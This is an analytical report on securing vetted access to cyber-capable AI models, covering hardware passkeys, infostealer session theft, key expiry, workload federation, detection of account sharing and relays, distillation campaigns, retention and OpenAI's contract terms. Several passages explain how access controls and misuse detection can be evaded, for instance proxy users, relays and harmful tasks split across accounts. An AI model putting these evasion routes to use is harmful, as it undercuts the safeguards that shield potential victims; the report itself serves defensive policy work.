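OpenAI soon tightened the rule. Mitchell (2026) reported in *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access* that individual members without a hardware-backed passkey by September 1 would go back to default model access. In August, OpenAI confirmed that the rule would cover every individual account in Daybreak, and it later gave existing users until October 1.

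Each user now needs two secure sign-in methods, including at least one hardware key certified under the FIDO2 industry standard. During registration, OpenAI checks signed information from the key about its model. This process, called attestation, prevents someone from passing off a software passkey as a hardware key. A user who disables Advanced Account Security or removes their last qualifying key can lose Daybreak approval. To regain it, they must repeat the identity check and reapply.

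The user's second sign-in method can be another kind of passkey, and OpenAI tells users they can keep other passkeys for signing in. If one of those is a synced passkey, the user could still share it without handing over the hardware key. OpenAI could prevent this by asking for the hardware key whenever someone turns Daybreak on, but its published rules don't mention such a check.

Organizations have different rules, because Advanced Account Security isn't available for enterprise-managed accounts. In April, OpenAI let organizations attest instead that their single sign-on used phishing-resistant login. With single sign-on, employees log in to their employer's system, which confirms their identity to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* now tells organizations to enforce single sign-on wherever they use Daybreak Red.

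Single sign-on lets an employer cut off a departing employee's access to every connected service by closing one account. But it is only as secure as the employer's login page, which might still accept a password and a texted code. So OpenAI itself checks the hardware key of an individual with Blue access, but it may have to rely on the employer's assurance that a company tester with access to the more dangerous Red models logs in securely. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI does verify that an organization has the required security setup before granting access, though it doesn't explain how.

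### Stolen sessions

In July, FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* correctly described a physical key as "something no phishing email can steal", but a thief can still steal the session that begins after the user taps the key.

The best recent evidence is Okta's August 2026 sample of data stolen from 5,871 computers by infostealers, malicious programs that copy passwords, session tokens and keys. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* counts the tokens for each company and how many had not passed their expiry date when the data appeared on Telegram. The percentages in the table are based on those counts.

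| Company | Tokens found | Not yet expired | Infected computers with a token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 (94%) | 4,144 (71%) |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 (71%) | 1,753 (30%) |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 (29%) | 404 (7%) |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 (73%) | 245 (4%) |

OpenAI's login tokens use an encrypted format, so Okta counted tokens in that format separately. It found 2,937, most of them from OpenAI. A thief can't read such a token but may be able to log in with it.

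Okta says it found AI-related tokens on most of the infected computers, but this seems to depend on counting Google logins, which also open Gmail and other Google services. The Anthropic figure is a better guide to how often an infected computer exposes an AI account. Okta also relied on expiry dates rather than successful logins, so some tokens may have stopped working earlier, for example because the user logged out or the company revoked them.

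The sample contains only infected computers, so we can't use it to estimate how likely an approved user's computer is to be infected. It also doesn't identify any vetted accounts. But if one of those 404 people had been an approved security researcher with a hardware key, the thief would still have had the session token.

One of the infected computers, in Israel, belonged to someone who had downloaded a tampered copy of the strategy game *Hearts of Iron IV*. The stolen data included OpenAI session data from that person's third Chrome profile. People often keep separate profiles for work and home, but an infostealer can read them all. This is a good reason to keep vetted access off a computer that someone also uses for games.

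Shorter sessions limit the damage a thief can do with a copied session token. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* describes a feature of the same name that shortens sessions and emails the user whenever someone logs in. Users can also see their active sessions and end any they don't recognize. The thief might not trigger a login email, however, because using a copied token doesn't require logging in.

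A better fix is to tie the session to the computer. Device-bound session credentials do this with a private key that stays on the machine, so a copied token fails on another one. Chrome 145 for Windows, released in March 2026, can support them, but each website must too. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists them among its requirements for vetted access. Malware that controls the computer could still use the session from there.

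Kirk, who works at Okta, recommends passkeys for a different problem, the mass registration of fake accounts. He writes that criminals can't share passkeys or create them in bulk, and that Okta has not yet seen any in the sign-up fraud it tracks. Okta sells login products, so it benefits from this advice. Its observation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because fraudsters have no reason to use passkeys on sites that accept passwords. Kirk also overstates how hard passkeys are to share, since people can share some synced passkeys and lend hardware keys.

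### How long a leaked key stays useful

Okta's sample also contained 24 working API keys for Google Gemini, OpenAI and two smaller services. Some newer infostealers look specifically for Anthropic and OpenAI keys in the files where programs store their settings. Okta mentions one case in which a stolen key cost an AI testing organization $600,000 in credits.

An expiry date limits how long a key works. Customers who create a key in Claude Console can choose a lifetime of three hours, one day, seven days, 30 days or any other period, or no expiry. An organization can set a maximum lifetime, which removes the "Never" option.

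If a key leaks once, at a random moment, and nobody notices, it keeps working for half of its lifetime on average. Stolen data often takes time to reach a buyer, so the table also shows the chance that the key still works three days after the leak.

| Key lifetime | Average time left | Longest time left | Chance it works three days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 182.5 days | 365 days | 99% |
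| Seven days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 57% |
| One hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 0% |

Replacing keys weekly instead of yearly cuts the average time a leaked key stays valid by a factor of 52. That would make a key much less valuable to a relay service, which needs to keep customers connected. It would do much less against an attacker who needs only an afternoon, because a weekly key that leaks at a random moment has a 98% chance of lasting at least four more hours.

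These figures hold only if a single key leaks. If an engineer puts each new key in the same exposed file, or works on an infected computer, the thief gets the replacements as well. An employee who sells access can also supply next week's key.

Key expiry also limits access by former employees. Anthropic's older workspace keys keep working after the employee who created them leaves, until they expire or somebody disables them. The newer personal keys stop working when the organization removes their owner. A company that still has workspace keys without an expiry date may be giving former employees access.

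### How a program proves where it runs

A program can't tap a hardware key, but it can use *workload identity federation*. This method replaces fixed API keys by having a system such as the company's cloud provider confirm the program's identity.

An administrator first tells Anthropic which provider to trust and which programs may have access. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* then describes an exchange that works like this for, say, a testing firm's code scanner:

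1. The cloud provider gives the scanner a signed statement that identifies it.
2. The scanner sends the statement to Anthropic.
3. Anthropic checks the provider's signature and compares the details with the administrator's rule.
4. If they match, Anthropic returns a temporary access token, which the scanner attaches to its requests.

The token lasts for an hour by default, and administrators can set it to anything from one minute to 24 hours. It can't last more than twice the time left on the cloud provider's statement, though it always lasts at least one minute. For example, if the statement expires in 10 minutes, the token lasts at most 20.

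Anyone who copies the token can still use it until it expires. The main benefit is that they can't get another one without the provider's statement. Anthropic also links each token to a named service account, which identifies a program rather than a person, so a firm can see which program made a request.

Anthropic warns that a permanent secret earlier in the chain can undo this protection. If an engineer has a fixed cloud password that can produce the signed statements, anyone who steals it can keep getting new tokens. An overly broad rule is also dangerous, because a firm that means to approve one scanner can end up giving access to every program in its cloud account.

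A firm can also think it has switched to federation when its programs still use ordinary API keys. Anthropic's software looks for an ordinary key before it tries federation, so a program with an old key left in its settings will keep using it without warning. Anthropic therefore tells customers to remove the key everywhere, check which credential the program is using, and then revoke the old key. A setting that refuses ordinary keys for vetted access would expose the mistake immediately.

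OpenAI also offers federation. According to OpenAI's *Workload identity federation*, a program can prove its identity with a signed token or, for the API, a certificate. But OpenAI still instructs organizations with Daybreak to use an API key from the approved project. Keys leaked from a company's other projects don't open Daybreak, but a key stolen from the approved project would work until it expires or somebody revokes it, unless a network restriction blocks it.

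### What Anthropic enforces and what customers attest

Some of Anthropic's requirements are settings that its system checks. For example, a Console workspace doesn't get vetted access until it meets the rule on API keys. When organizations apply, Anthropic asks them to attest that they meet other requirements.

| Tier | Rule the Console enforces | Protections the organization attests to |
|---|---|---|
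| Defense Access, until December 15, 2026 | API keys must expire within seven days | Multi-factor login (a second proof besides the password), keys replaced at least every seven days |
| Defense Access, from December 15 | No API keys | Phishing-resistant login |
| Red Team Access | No API keys | Phishing-resistant login, company-domain accounts, company-controlled devices, outbound network controls, background checks |
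| Specialized Access | No API keys | Everything for Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |

For the two upper tiers, Anthropic also asks organizations to attest that they replace API keys every seven days, even though the Console doesn't allow keys. The attestation may be meant for customers who reach Claude through other cloud platforms, but Anthropic doesn't explain.

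The difference between the columns matters most when a customer makes an honest mistake. A security manager may believe that every tester uses a hardware key, unaware that the company's login page still accepts a texted code as a backup. If Anthropic relies on the manager's statement, it won't learn of the problem until someone exploits it. A dishonest applicant could also sign a false statement.

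Anthropic could check some of this itself. When a company's login system confirms an employee's identity, it can usually also report how that person logged in, and Anthropic could refuse vetted access after a weak login. A dishonest company could falsify the report, but an honest one would learn that it had been allowing weak logins. Background checks and control of devices are harder to verify from outside, so occasional audits make more sense for those.

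**Company-controlled devices** address the problem of the infected gaming computer. Anthropic requires malware protection only for Specialized Access, which is surprising because a stolen Red Team session would also be valuable. Most companies that control their employees' computers probably install such protection anyway, so requiring it for Red Team access would add little work. Individuals with Defense Access have nobody to manage their computers, so session theft is a bigger concern for them.

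**Network restrictions** reject requests from internet addresses that aren't on the organization's approved list. OpenAI requires them by default for API access to GPT-6 Cyber, and Anthropic offers them as an option. These restrictions don't stop someone working from inside the approved network, as the group in the Mythos Preview leak may have done.

The outbound network controls that Anthropic asks about limit where a company's own computers can send data. They might stop an infected computer from uploading a session token, but they don't prevent a thief who already has the token from using it elsewhere.

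### Costs for automated work and account recovery

Federation saves a large company work once it is running, because nobody has to replace keys by hand. Anthropic's software requests each new token two minutes before the old one expires, so long jobs can continue uninterrupted. If these requests keep failing, the program gets an error 30 seconds before expiry, so an outage at the company's identity provider can also stop its security scans.

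Small users have to set up an identity provider, a service account and a rule, where previously they could paste in a key. GitHub Actions, a common service for running code automatically, can act as the provider, so a researcher doesn't need a corporate cloud system. But a script that runs on a laptop may have no provider to give it an identity. From December 15, a researcher with Defense Access who relies on such scripts will have to move them or use vetted access through a normal login.

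Weekly keys cause more routine trouble. Anthropic emails a warning one day before a seven-day key expires, and sends none for keys with shorter lifetimes. If a seven-day key expires on a Sunday, the Saturday warning may go unread and Monday's scan results will be missing. An expired key can't be reactivated, so someone has to create and install a new one. Federation is more secure and more convenient than weekly keys, as long as the customer can set it up.

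Strong logins also make recovery harder. With an ordinary account, OpenAI can verify locked-out users and email them a one-time login. Advanced Account Security removes that option because a thief who had taken over the user's email could use it too. Users get recovery keys instead. Each key works once and starts a 48-hour wait. OpenAI's support staff can't shorten the wait, and someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently.

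The 48-hour wait is long for someone responding to an attack. A second hardware key, stored away from the first, avoids it in most cases and costs little compared with the lost work. Recovery keys need the same care because someone can copy them, though the wait gives the real owner some time to notice.

Company accounts are easier to recover because the employer can reset an employee's login, but an attacker may try to trick the help desk into resetting it. Companies with vetted access should therefore make the help desk confirm who is asking, for example by calling the employee's manager, before it registers a new hardware key.

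### What an approved user can still do

All these controls depend on the account holder wanting to keep other people out. If Dana still wants to help her friend, she can log in on the friend's computer with her hardware key and leave the session open. With shorter sessions, she has to come back more often. She can also lend the friend her laptop and key, or let the friend control her laptop remotely, the way the North Korean workers controlled laptops in American homes.

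She could also relay someone else's questions through her own computer. The developer would see her login, her device and her usual network address, so tying the session to her device wouldn't help. An employer can make this harder by blocking remote control software and unapproved programs on the devices it controls, but an individual with Defense Access has no employer to do that.

If Dana asks the questions herself as a proxy user, even a controlled laptop makes little difference, because she can read the answer on the screen and repeat it over the phone. Login rules do even less to stop a front organization, which can buy hardware keys for its testers, set up federation and list its office's network address, all at modest cost.

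The ratings below are judgments based on how each control works. They assume that the developer has enforced the control properly.

| Control | Shared login | Stolen or resold key | Front organization | Proxy user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware-key login | Strong at a distance, weak if the holder logs in for the friend | None for API keys | None | None |
| Device-bound sessions | Some, since the friend needs a device where the holder has logged in | None for API keys, but strong against copied session tokens | None | None |
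| Seven-day keys | None | Some, but little against a quick attacker or a repeat seller | None | None |
| Workload identity federation | None | Strong against copied keys, weak if an insider runs a relay | None | None |
| Network restrictions | Some, unless the friend connects through the approved network | Strong, unless the thief is inside the approved network | Little, since the front chooses the network | None |
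| Company-controlled devices | Some, if the company blocks remote control | Some, by preventing infections | None, since the front controls the devices | Little, since answers can leave by phone |

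## Detecting sharing, resale and relayed use

Login controls can't stop an approved user from helping an outsider, but the developer may still notice, because a second person usually changes how an account is used. The developer can check login patterns, use of the model, and links between accounts. No AI developer has published error rates for detecting transfers of vetted access. Existing error rates come from research on company accounts, social networks, an online game and public chatbot logs, and the largest investigations of AI accounts concern ordinary accounts, not vetted ones.

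Every signal also has innocent causes, and security work produces plenty of them:

| Group | Signal | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Two sessions at once | An agent runs on a server while its owner works on a laptop |
| Login | A new device | The user replaced a phone |
| Login | Logins from two distant cities within minutes | A company network makes the user appear to be elsewhere |
| Use | A jump in volume | The user is responding to an attack or has started using an agent |
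| Use | Activity at odd hours | The user is traveling, or has scheduled a scan for the night |
| Use | Unrelated projects | A researcher hunts for flaws in several companies' products |
| Use | A change of language or style | The user is bilingual, or an agent writes the prompts |
| Use | Work outside the stated purpose | The user has a new assignment |
| Links | Several accounts with one payment card | One employer pays for all of them |
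| Links | Several accounts on one network address | Colleagues share an office |
| Links | Accounts active at the same moments | Scheduled jobs start on the hour |
| Links | The same prompt from many accounts | A popular tool adds it automatically |

### Login signals

If someone logs in to Dana's account from Boston and again from Denver ten minutes later, two people are probably using it. Security teams call this *impossible travel*. But the developer can only estimate each location from an internet address. A company VPN, which sends employees' traffic through the company's servers, can make someone in Denver appear to be in Boston.

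Simultaneous sessions are weaker evidence of account sharing now that people use agents. A researcher may leave an agent running on a cloud server overnight while using the same account from home. The developer can more easily distinguish the agent's activity from the researcher's if the agent has its own credential, such as a service account.

*A Large-Scale Analysis of Attacker Activity in Compromised Enterprise Accounts* (2020) used rules based on location and device to classify sessions on company accounts as the owner's or a hijacker's. The rules misclassified 2 owner sessions as hijacked, a false-positive rate of 11%, and missed 9 hijacker sessions, or 22%. These percentages imply a sample of only about 18 owner sessions and 41 hijacker sessions, so the true rates could be quite different.

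Hijackers can avoid such rules by connecting from places that match the owner's usual ones. A friend who works in the same building as Dana would match Dana's usual location without trying.

API keys don't involve a login, so the developer has to rely on the network address and the requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used one company's stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack other organizations. Anthropic doesn't say how it found them or whether the company noticed. If the key had expired after seven days, the criminals would have had to steal at least two replacements.

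### Use signals

A busy relay is easy to tell from a single user once somebody examines the account. In another of Anthropic's cases, an ordinary account served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Its operator had logged in through proxies that a banned account farm also used. Even so, one customer had time to draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour.

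Two people who share an account quietly are harder to find. The usual approach is to compare an account's recent behavior with its past. Lee and Kim (2026), in *You Are Not My Teammate*, tried this on *League of Legends*, an online game in which some players pay experts to raise their rank. They described each player with 12 numbers, such as the variety of characters they chose and their share of the team's damage, then measured how much the last 5 matches differed from the 20 before them.

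The method flagged 15 of 100 ordinary accounts. Nobody knows how many of those were shared, so the false-positive rate could be anywhere from zero to about 15%. It also flagged 8 of 10 test accounts, whose owners played every match themselves and changed their style on instruction. In an access program, all eight detections would be false positives, because nobody had shared an account. The method detects changes in behavior, which can also occur when a security researcher starts a new project.

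Lee and Kim also acknowledge that long-running sharing becomes part of the baseline. If Dana's friend has used her account every evening since she got it, the developer has no earlier pattern to compare with.

A developer might instead try to recognize people by how they write. *PromptPrint* (Patel, Narayan and Patel, 2026) tested this on 20,680 real ChatGPT prompts from 1,034 users. After learning from 16 prompts per person, the best system in the study correctly identified 64.2% of the time which of about 828 known people had written a new prompt, compared with roughly 0.1% for guessing.

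Telling a known user from a stranger is closer to what a developer needs, but it is much harder. The researchers measured this with the *equal error rate*, which is the error rate when a system's strictness is set so that it rejects the same share of genuine users as it accepts of strangers. The lowest rate in the study was 38.1%, and guessing would give 50%.

That figure probably makes the method look worse than it would be in practice. The researchers compared each stranger's prompt with every known user and kept the closest match, while a developer would compare a prompt only with earlier ones from the same account. A developer could also combine dozens of prompts before deciding. But the error rate would have to be much lower before a developer could justify accusing anyone based on writing style.

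Patel and colleagues also found that a person's style shifts with the topic and the length of the prompt. When another model rewrote the prompts completely, correct identification fell to 42.9%. This is a serious problem for coding work, where an agent may write most of the prompts.

Work outside the stated purpose is probably the most useful signal for detecting a proxy user, and a firm can check for it quickly if it has numbered its approved tests.

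### Links between accounts

Relays spread their customers over many accounts, so a developer can look for accounts that have too much in common. *Connecting The Dots To Combat Collective Fraud* (2021) describes a simple method that links accounts using the same network address within a short time and treats a large cluster as a sign of fraud. The paper argues that two normal accounts will rarely share an address so close together in time, but acknowledges that it can happen.

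Accounts in a vetted program routinely share an address, because an approved firm's testers may all work from one office. Checking for shared addresses is more useful for finding one that connects two firms with no known relationship. A fraudster can also avoid detection by paying for a different address for each account. The paper predicted that the cost would discourage this, but the relays of 2026 do it regularly.

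Developers can also compare what the accounts send. *Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (2015) grouped Twitter accounts that posted similar messages and judged 9,362 of the groups to be compromised. That judgment was wrong for only 4% of them, but those 377 groups contained 12,382 accounts. On Facebook, it was wrong for 22 of 671 groups.

These percentages are not comparable with the 11% for the login rules. The 4% is the share of flagged groups that were innocent, while a false-positive rate is the share of innocent users that a detector flags. If few users are guilty, most of the users a detector flags can be innocent even when its false-positive rate is low.

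Many of the detection mistakes on social networks came from a few popular applications that posted similar messages for all their users. The 2015 paper's solution was a list of harmless applications, which was expected to grow by about three a year. AI developers face the same problem with coding tools, which may attach identical instructions to every customer's requests.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

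The best public evidence that a developer can find hidden users comes from the distillation campaigns against Claude. All of it concerns ordinary accounts, and Anthropic has not published the records behind its figures.

The distillation campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax that Anthropic disclosed in February used about 24,000 accounts for 16 million exchanges. One relay network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with other customers' ordinary traffic to make the distillation harder to notice.

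Anthropic first had to find the accounts that belonged together. Tens of thousands of variations on a prompt look suspicious when they come from hundreds of coordinated accounts and all target one narrow ability, even if a single prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst looks harmless. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods, followed identical patterns and were active at coordinated times.

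Anthropic then had to work out who was behind the traffic. It used network addresses and the request details that pointed to particular employees. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people on their own platforms. The timing of MiniMax's traffic matched its public product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

*Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a June 10 letter to two US senators, accused operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba of a later and larger campaign. Anthropic said they generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

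By September, Anthropic had raised its count for Alibaba to more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. That period overlaps with the one in the letter, so the two totals can't be added together. The company also gave figures for other campaigns, from which one can work out how busy the average account was:

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges or requests | Period | Average per account per day |
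|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba at its peak | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | 1 day | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Alibaba, as described in the letter | Almost 25,000 | Over 28.8 million | 45 days | About 26 |
| Xiaomi | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 days | About 6 |

Six requests a day per account is light use even for one person, so a limit on volume per account would have missed this campaign. Moonshot was secretly forwarding its own customers' questions to Claude, so the content would have been as varied as any relay's. Anthropic presumably found the campaign through links between the accounts.

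Attribution is harder when several companies use the same relay. Qian argues that Anthropic was wrong in February to describe the proxies as something a few AI labs had designed for distillation. She thinks most customers simply want to use Claude. The September findings partly support her, because some accounts in a pool that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. But Anthropic also found that at least one lab, MiniMax, had set up its own relay through a shell company.

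Anthropic has an interest in these findings. It competes with the companies it accuses, and it cites distillation as a reason for tighter chip export controls. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that OpenAI and Google have documented similar campaigns. This makes the general claim more believable but doesn't confirm Anthropic's numbers. The paper also points out that the public figures cover only the campaigns the companies detected and disclosed. Without knowing how many they missed, nobody can calculate a detection rate.

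### Why one shared account is harder to find

Most of the clues in those investigations came from comparing accounts. If Dana shares her login with one friend, there are no matching accounts, no common payment card and no flood of similar prompts. Her account might go from 40 requests a day to 60, so Anthropic could miss it even while finding thousands of fraudulent accounts.

Anthropic reported in September that it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. This suggests that restricted access has so far prevented attempts at bulk extraction, but it isn't evidence that nobody shares access to the models. In April, outsiders had been using Mythos Preview to build websites, reportedly without Anthropic noticing.

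CNAS groups the available signals by what the user asks, the identity given for the account, where the requests come from and how the user behaves over time. A relay can disguise everything except the prompts, because the model has to read them. A proxy user has even less to disguise, because their identity and network address are genuine.

Qian warns that a careful attacker could also split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts and send them through different accounts, which a developer would find much harder to connect than spam. If the accounts are with different developers, each company sees only some of the parts. According to CNAS, American companies are slow to share such signals because they are unsure how to apply antitrust law and the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what providers may disclose about customers. CNAS proposes that they exchange coded fingerprints of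 suspicious activity instead of the prompts. Vetted programs could go further and ask applicants to let developers compare warnings about them.

Developers have far fewer vetted accounts than ordinary ones to monitor, so they can review suspicious ones individually. They also know who is supposed to be using each account and roughly what for.

### Why most flagged users may be innocent

Suppose a vetted program has 5,000 users and 50 of them share their access. A detector that catches 80% of the sharers finds 40 people. How many of the other 4,950 users it wrongly flags depends on its false-positive rate. These figures are invented, except for the 11% rate, which comes from the login rules.

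| False-positive rate | Sharers flagged | Honest users flagged | Share of flagged users who are sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 40 | About 545 | 7% |
| 2% | 40 | 99 | 29% |
| 0.2% | 40 | About 10 | 80% |

Even at a 2% false-positive rate, a program that automatically suspended everyone the detector flagged would cut off about five honest users for every two sharers. The ratio gets worse when sharing is rarer. If only 5 people were sharing, the same detector would catch 4 of them and flag 100 honest users.

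Repeating the test also increases the number of honest users who are falsely flagged. If the program ran the test every month and the errors were independent, about 22% of honest users would get at least one false flag within a year at the 2% rate, or more than 1,000 people. At 0.2%, it would be about 120 people. In practice the errors would not be independent, because someone who travels constantly would keep getting flagged for the same reason. Fewer people would therefore be affected, but some would be flagged repeatedly.

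Requiring two signals can reduce false positives. Suppose a second signal appears in 10% of honest users and 80% of sharers, and is unrelated to the first. Requiring both lowers the false-positive rate from 2% to 0.2%, but only 64% of sharers show both, so the detector finds 32 sharers instead of 40. The two signals also need to have different innocent causes. For example, a single business trip can produce both a new city and unusual hours.

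Human review is the other option, and a vetted program is small enough for it. At the 2% rate, a reviewer would have 139 cases, which would take about 70 hours at half an hour each. For 10 million ordinary users, the same rate would produce almost 200,000 false flags, which helps explain why developers rely heavily on automation for ordinary accounts.

The reviewer needs information that the detector didn't have, because someone who looks at the same login record will probably reach the same conclusion. A call to the employer can establish that the tester was in Denver that week, or that the firm has a new client. If the employer is a front organization, a call won't work, and the reviewer should instead ask for something an outsider can confirm, such as the client's written permission for the test. Reviewing flagged accounts won't find the 10 sharers whom the detector missed.

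### How data retention limits detection

A developer can't compare this week's prompts with last month's if it has deleted the older ones. Many business customers have *zero data retention*, under which the developer doesn't store prompts or answers once the model has replied. Under Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may still keep content for up to two years if its automated systems flag it. This preserves evidence of a dangerous request, but a single request rarely reveals sharing.

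In May 2026, Anthropic investigated a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in unsupported countries, some at military institutions, access to Claude. The platform used a service with zero data retention to hide what the scientists asked. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days, and the scientists kept reaching Claude through partners that kept no data.

Since June, when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Thirty days of records is enough to spot a sudden change in how an account is used, but not to show what the account looked like before a sharing arrangement that began in the spring, unless the developer keeps summaries, such as typical hours and volume, for longer.

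The Cyber Verification Program also requires retention, but its exemption covers internal work with every model in the program. Anthropic therefore has the least to examine from some of the organizations whose staff have the loosest safeguards. It still screens their requests in real time and presumably sees their logins and billing.

The exemptions respond to customer pressure. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes the change as a reversal less than three months after the rule began. The headline overstates the change, because Anthropic's *Covered Models* still gives 30-day retention as the default in November and offers eligible customers only a temporary alternative for Fable.

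The permanent alternative is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic announced in September and planned to introduce in phases from the fall. Customers can keep the data in cloud storage they control, while Anthropic's automated systems search it for serious misuse and signs of stolen credentials. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the warnings go directly to the customer and that no Anthropic employee has to review them.

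This arrangement is good for a stolen key, since the customer wants to know and can revoke the key at once. It should also work when one tester in an honest firm lends out a login. It would be nearly useless against a front organization, which would receive the warnings about itself. To address this, Anthropic could also send serious or repeated warnings to its own staff, or at least a count of them without the text.

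Detection is also harder when customers reach Claude through a cloud company. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, the retained data stays with Amazon. CNAS notes that Amazon promises not to share customers' prompts and answers with the companies that make the models, so a developer may see little or nothing of how customers use its model there.

Bedrock also doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags, which the Cyber Verification Program normally requires. For now, Anthropic offers the program on Bedrock only to organizations that have a data retention exemption. This excludes most customers, but it also means that the only vetted users on Bedrock are those whose data nobody has to keep. On Google's Agent Platform, by contrast, customers must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model they use in the program.

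### Privacy and wrongful suspension

Customers have good reasons to resist monitoring. A penetration tester's prompts may describe unrepaired flaws in a client's network, and anyone who stole 30 days of them would have a list of targets. Banks and law firms must also follow rules about who may read certain documents. Anthropic found that many such customers accept human review but want their own employees to do it.

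A system that can recognize Dana's friend by the writing style of his prompts could also identify someone who uses a separate account to ask about an illness or a dispute with an employer. Patel and colleagues warn that this can happen without the user's knowledge. Their system was wrong so often that the benefit doesn't justify building a style profile of every vetted user.

Developers should start with logins, usage volume and links between accounts, which reveal much less about a person than prompts do, and read prompts only when several of these signals suggest a violation. Anthropic already has a similar limit for its own staff, who by default can't read business customers' retained conversations on its most capable models. A small group of approved reviewers can do so in particular circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and Anthropic records each access in a log the reviewers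 can't alter.

Wrongful suspension can do serious harm in security work. Someone responding to an attack will be working at odd hours, from a borrowed laptop, with far more requests than usual, and losing access would hurt most then. Before suspending an account, the developer could ask the user to tap a hardware key again. With ordinary accounts, Anthropic can require an identity check when it sees signs of resale, and it bans users who fail. Either check would quickly clear most honest users and stop a thief who had copied a session token, but it wouldn't expose a proxy user or an account holder who is willing to come back and pass the check for a friend.

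If doubts remain, the developer could return the account to standard safeguards while a person investigates. An honest analyst could then keep reading logs and reviewing code, though some requests would fail, and an outsider would lose the part of the access that required vetting. The review should be quick, because an analyst who waits a week may miss the whole incident. For the most dangerous requests, such as a working exploit for a system outside the stated purpose, it makes more sense to hold the answer until someone has checked, since the developer can't take it back.

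## Writing and enforcing the ban on sharing and resale

A developer's options for dealing with a transfer depend partly on the contract the approved customer signed. OpenAI publishes the contract for its cyber program, so outsiders can read what a customer promises and what it stands to lose. The contract gives OpenAI strong powers over approved firms, but it doesn't bind a reseller who never signed it. Developers have to rely on technical blocks, the courts or the government against those resellers.

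### OpenAI's addendum, clause by clause

An organization that joins OpenAI's program accepts six clauses on top of OpenAI's standard business agreement. The clauses use the program's original name, Trusted Access for Cyber.

Under clause 1, the customer guarantees that the answers in its application are true and must tell OpenAI in writing if anything material changes while it uses the program. Giving a false answer or failing to report a material change is a material breach, meaning one serious enough that the other side can usually end the contract. For example, if a firm truthfully writes in March that it will test only its own products, then takes on outside clients in June, it breaks clause 1 if it doesn't tell OpenAI.

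Clause 2 lets only the customer's "own personnel" use the access, and only for legitimate, defensive and authorized security work. The addendum doesn't define personnel, so it's unclear whether a contractor on a two-week job counts.

Clause 3 bans "cyber abuse", such as stealing credentials or attacking live systems without authorization. It also bans helping sanctioned entities or known malicious hackers. A proxy user who runs requests for any of them therefore breaks the clause, even if every request looks like normal testing.

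Clause 4 bans two kinds of transfer. The customer may not share its approved credentials with third parties, and it may not share or sell access to the capabilities without OpenAI's written consent. The second ban matters because some transfers don't involve handing over a credential. It clearly covers a relay, or a chatbot that passes strangers' questions to the approved account. It may not cover a tester who texts one answer to a friend, since the friend arguably received information rather than access. In that case, OpenAI would do better to rely on clause 2, because OpenAI never approved work for the friend.

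The same clause makes the customer responsible for everything anyone does with its credentials. The customer must also notify OpenAI immediately if it knows of or reasonably suspects unauthorized use. Unauthorized use includes use by the customer's own staff for a purpose OpenAI didn't approve.

Clause 5 lets OpenAI do whatever it considers necessary to protect its services. It can suspend or end a customer's access without a refund, ask for more documents, add conditions or go to court. It doesn't have to prove a breach first, which helps when an attacker needs only an afternoon to do damage. But the clause doesn't entitle the customer to a warning, a hearing or an appeal.

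Clause 6 is an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses. If a thief used a testing firm's leaked key to attack a hospital, and the hospital won $5 million from OpenAI, the firm might have to pay that sum and OpenAI's legal fees. The limits on a customer's liability in OpenAI's standard agreement don't apply to the addendum, so the amount could exceed the firm's total assets.

The indemnity applies only to use that violates the addendum, and if the firm had guarded the key well, it could argue that it did nothing wrong. Clause 4 would weaken that argument because it makes the firm responsible for all activity. The indemnity also covers only money owed to third parties, so OpenAI would have to claim the cost of its own investigation separately.

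OpenAI's additional terms for government work allow only defensive work for an approved government mission, government systems or protected infrastructure. A defense contractor approved to protect an army network, for example, may not use the access to protect its own email. The terms also rule out "resale, proxying, embedding" (building the model into another product) and any "downstream third-party use". OpenAI could copy the phrase about downstream use into the ordinary addendum to help settle the case of the tester and the friend.

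### Ordinary accounts and Anthropic's programs

OpenAI's rule for ordinary accounts is much simpler: an account is for the person who created it, and anyone else should sign up for their own. OpenAI explains that sharing can expose the owner's personal and payment data and makes misuse more likely. Under the policy, an owner should change the password and turn on two-factor login if a stranger gets in, but doesn't have to tell OpenAI. Leaving out a reporting requirement is reasonable when the owner suffers most of the damage, but a leak of vetted access mainly endangers other people.

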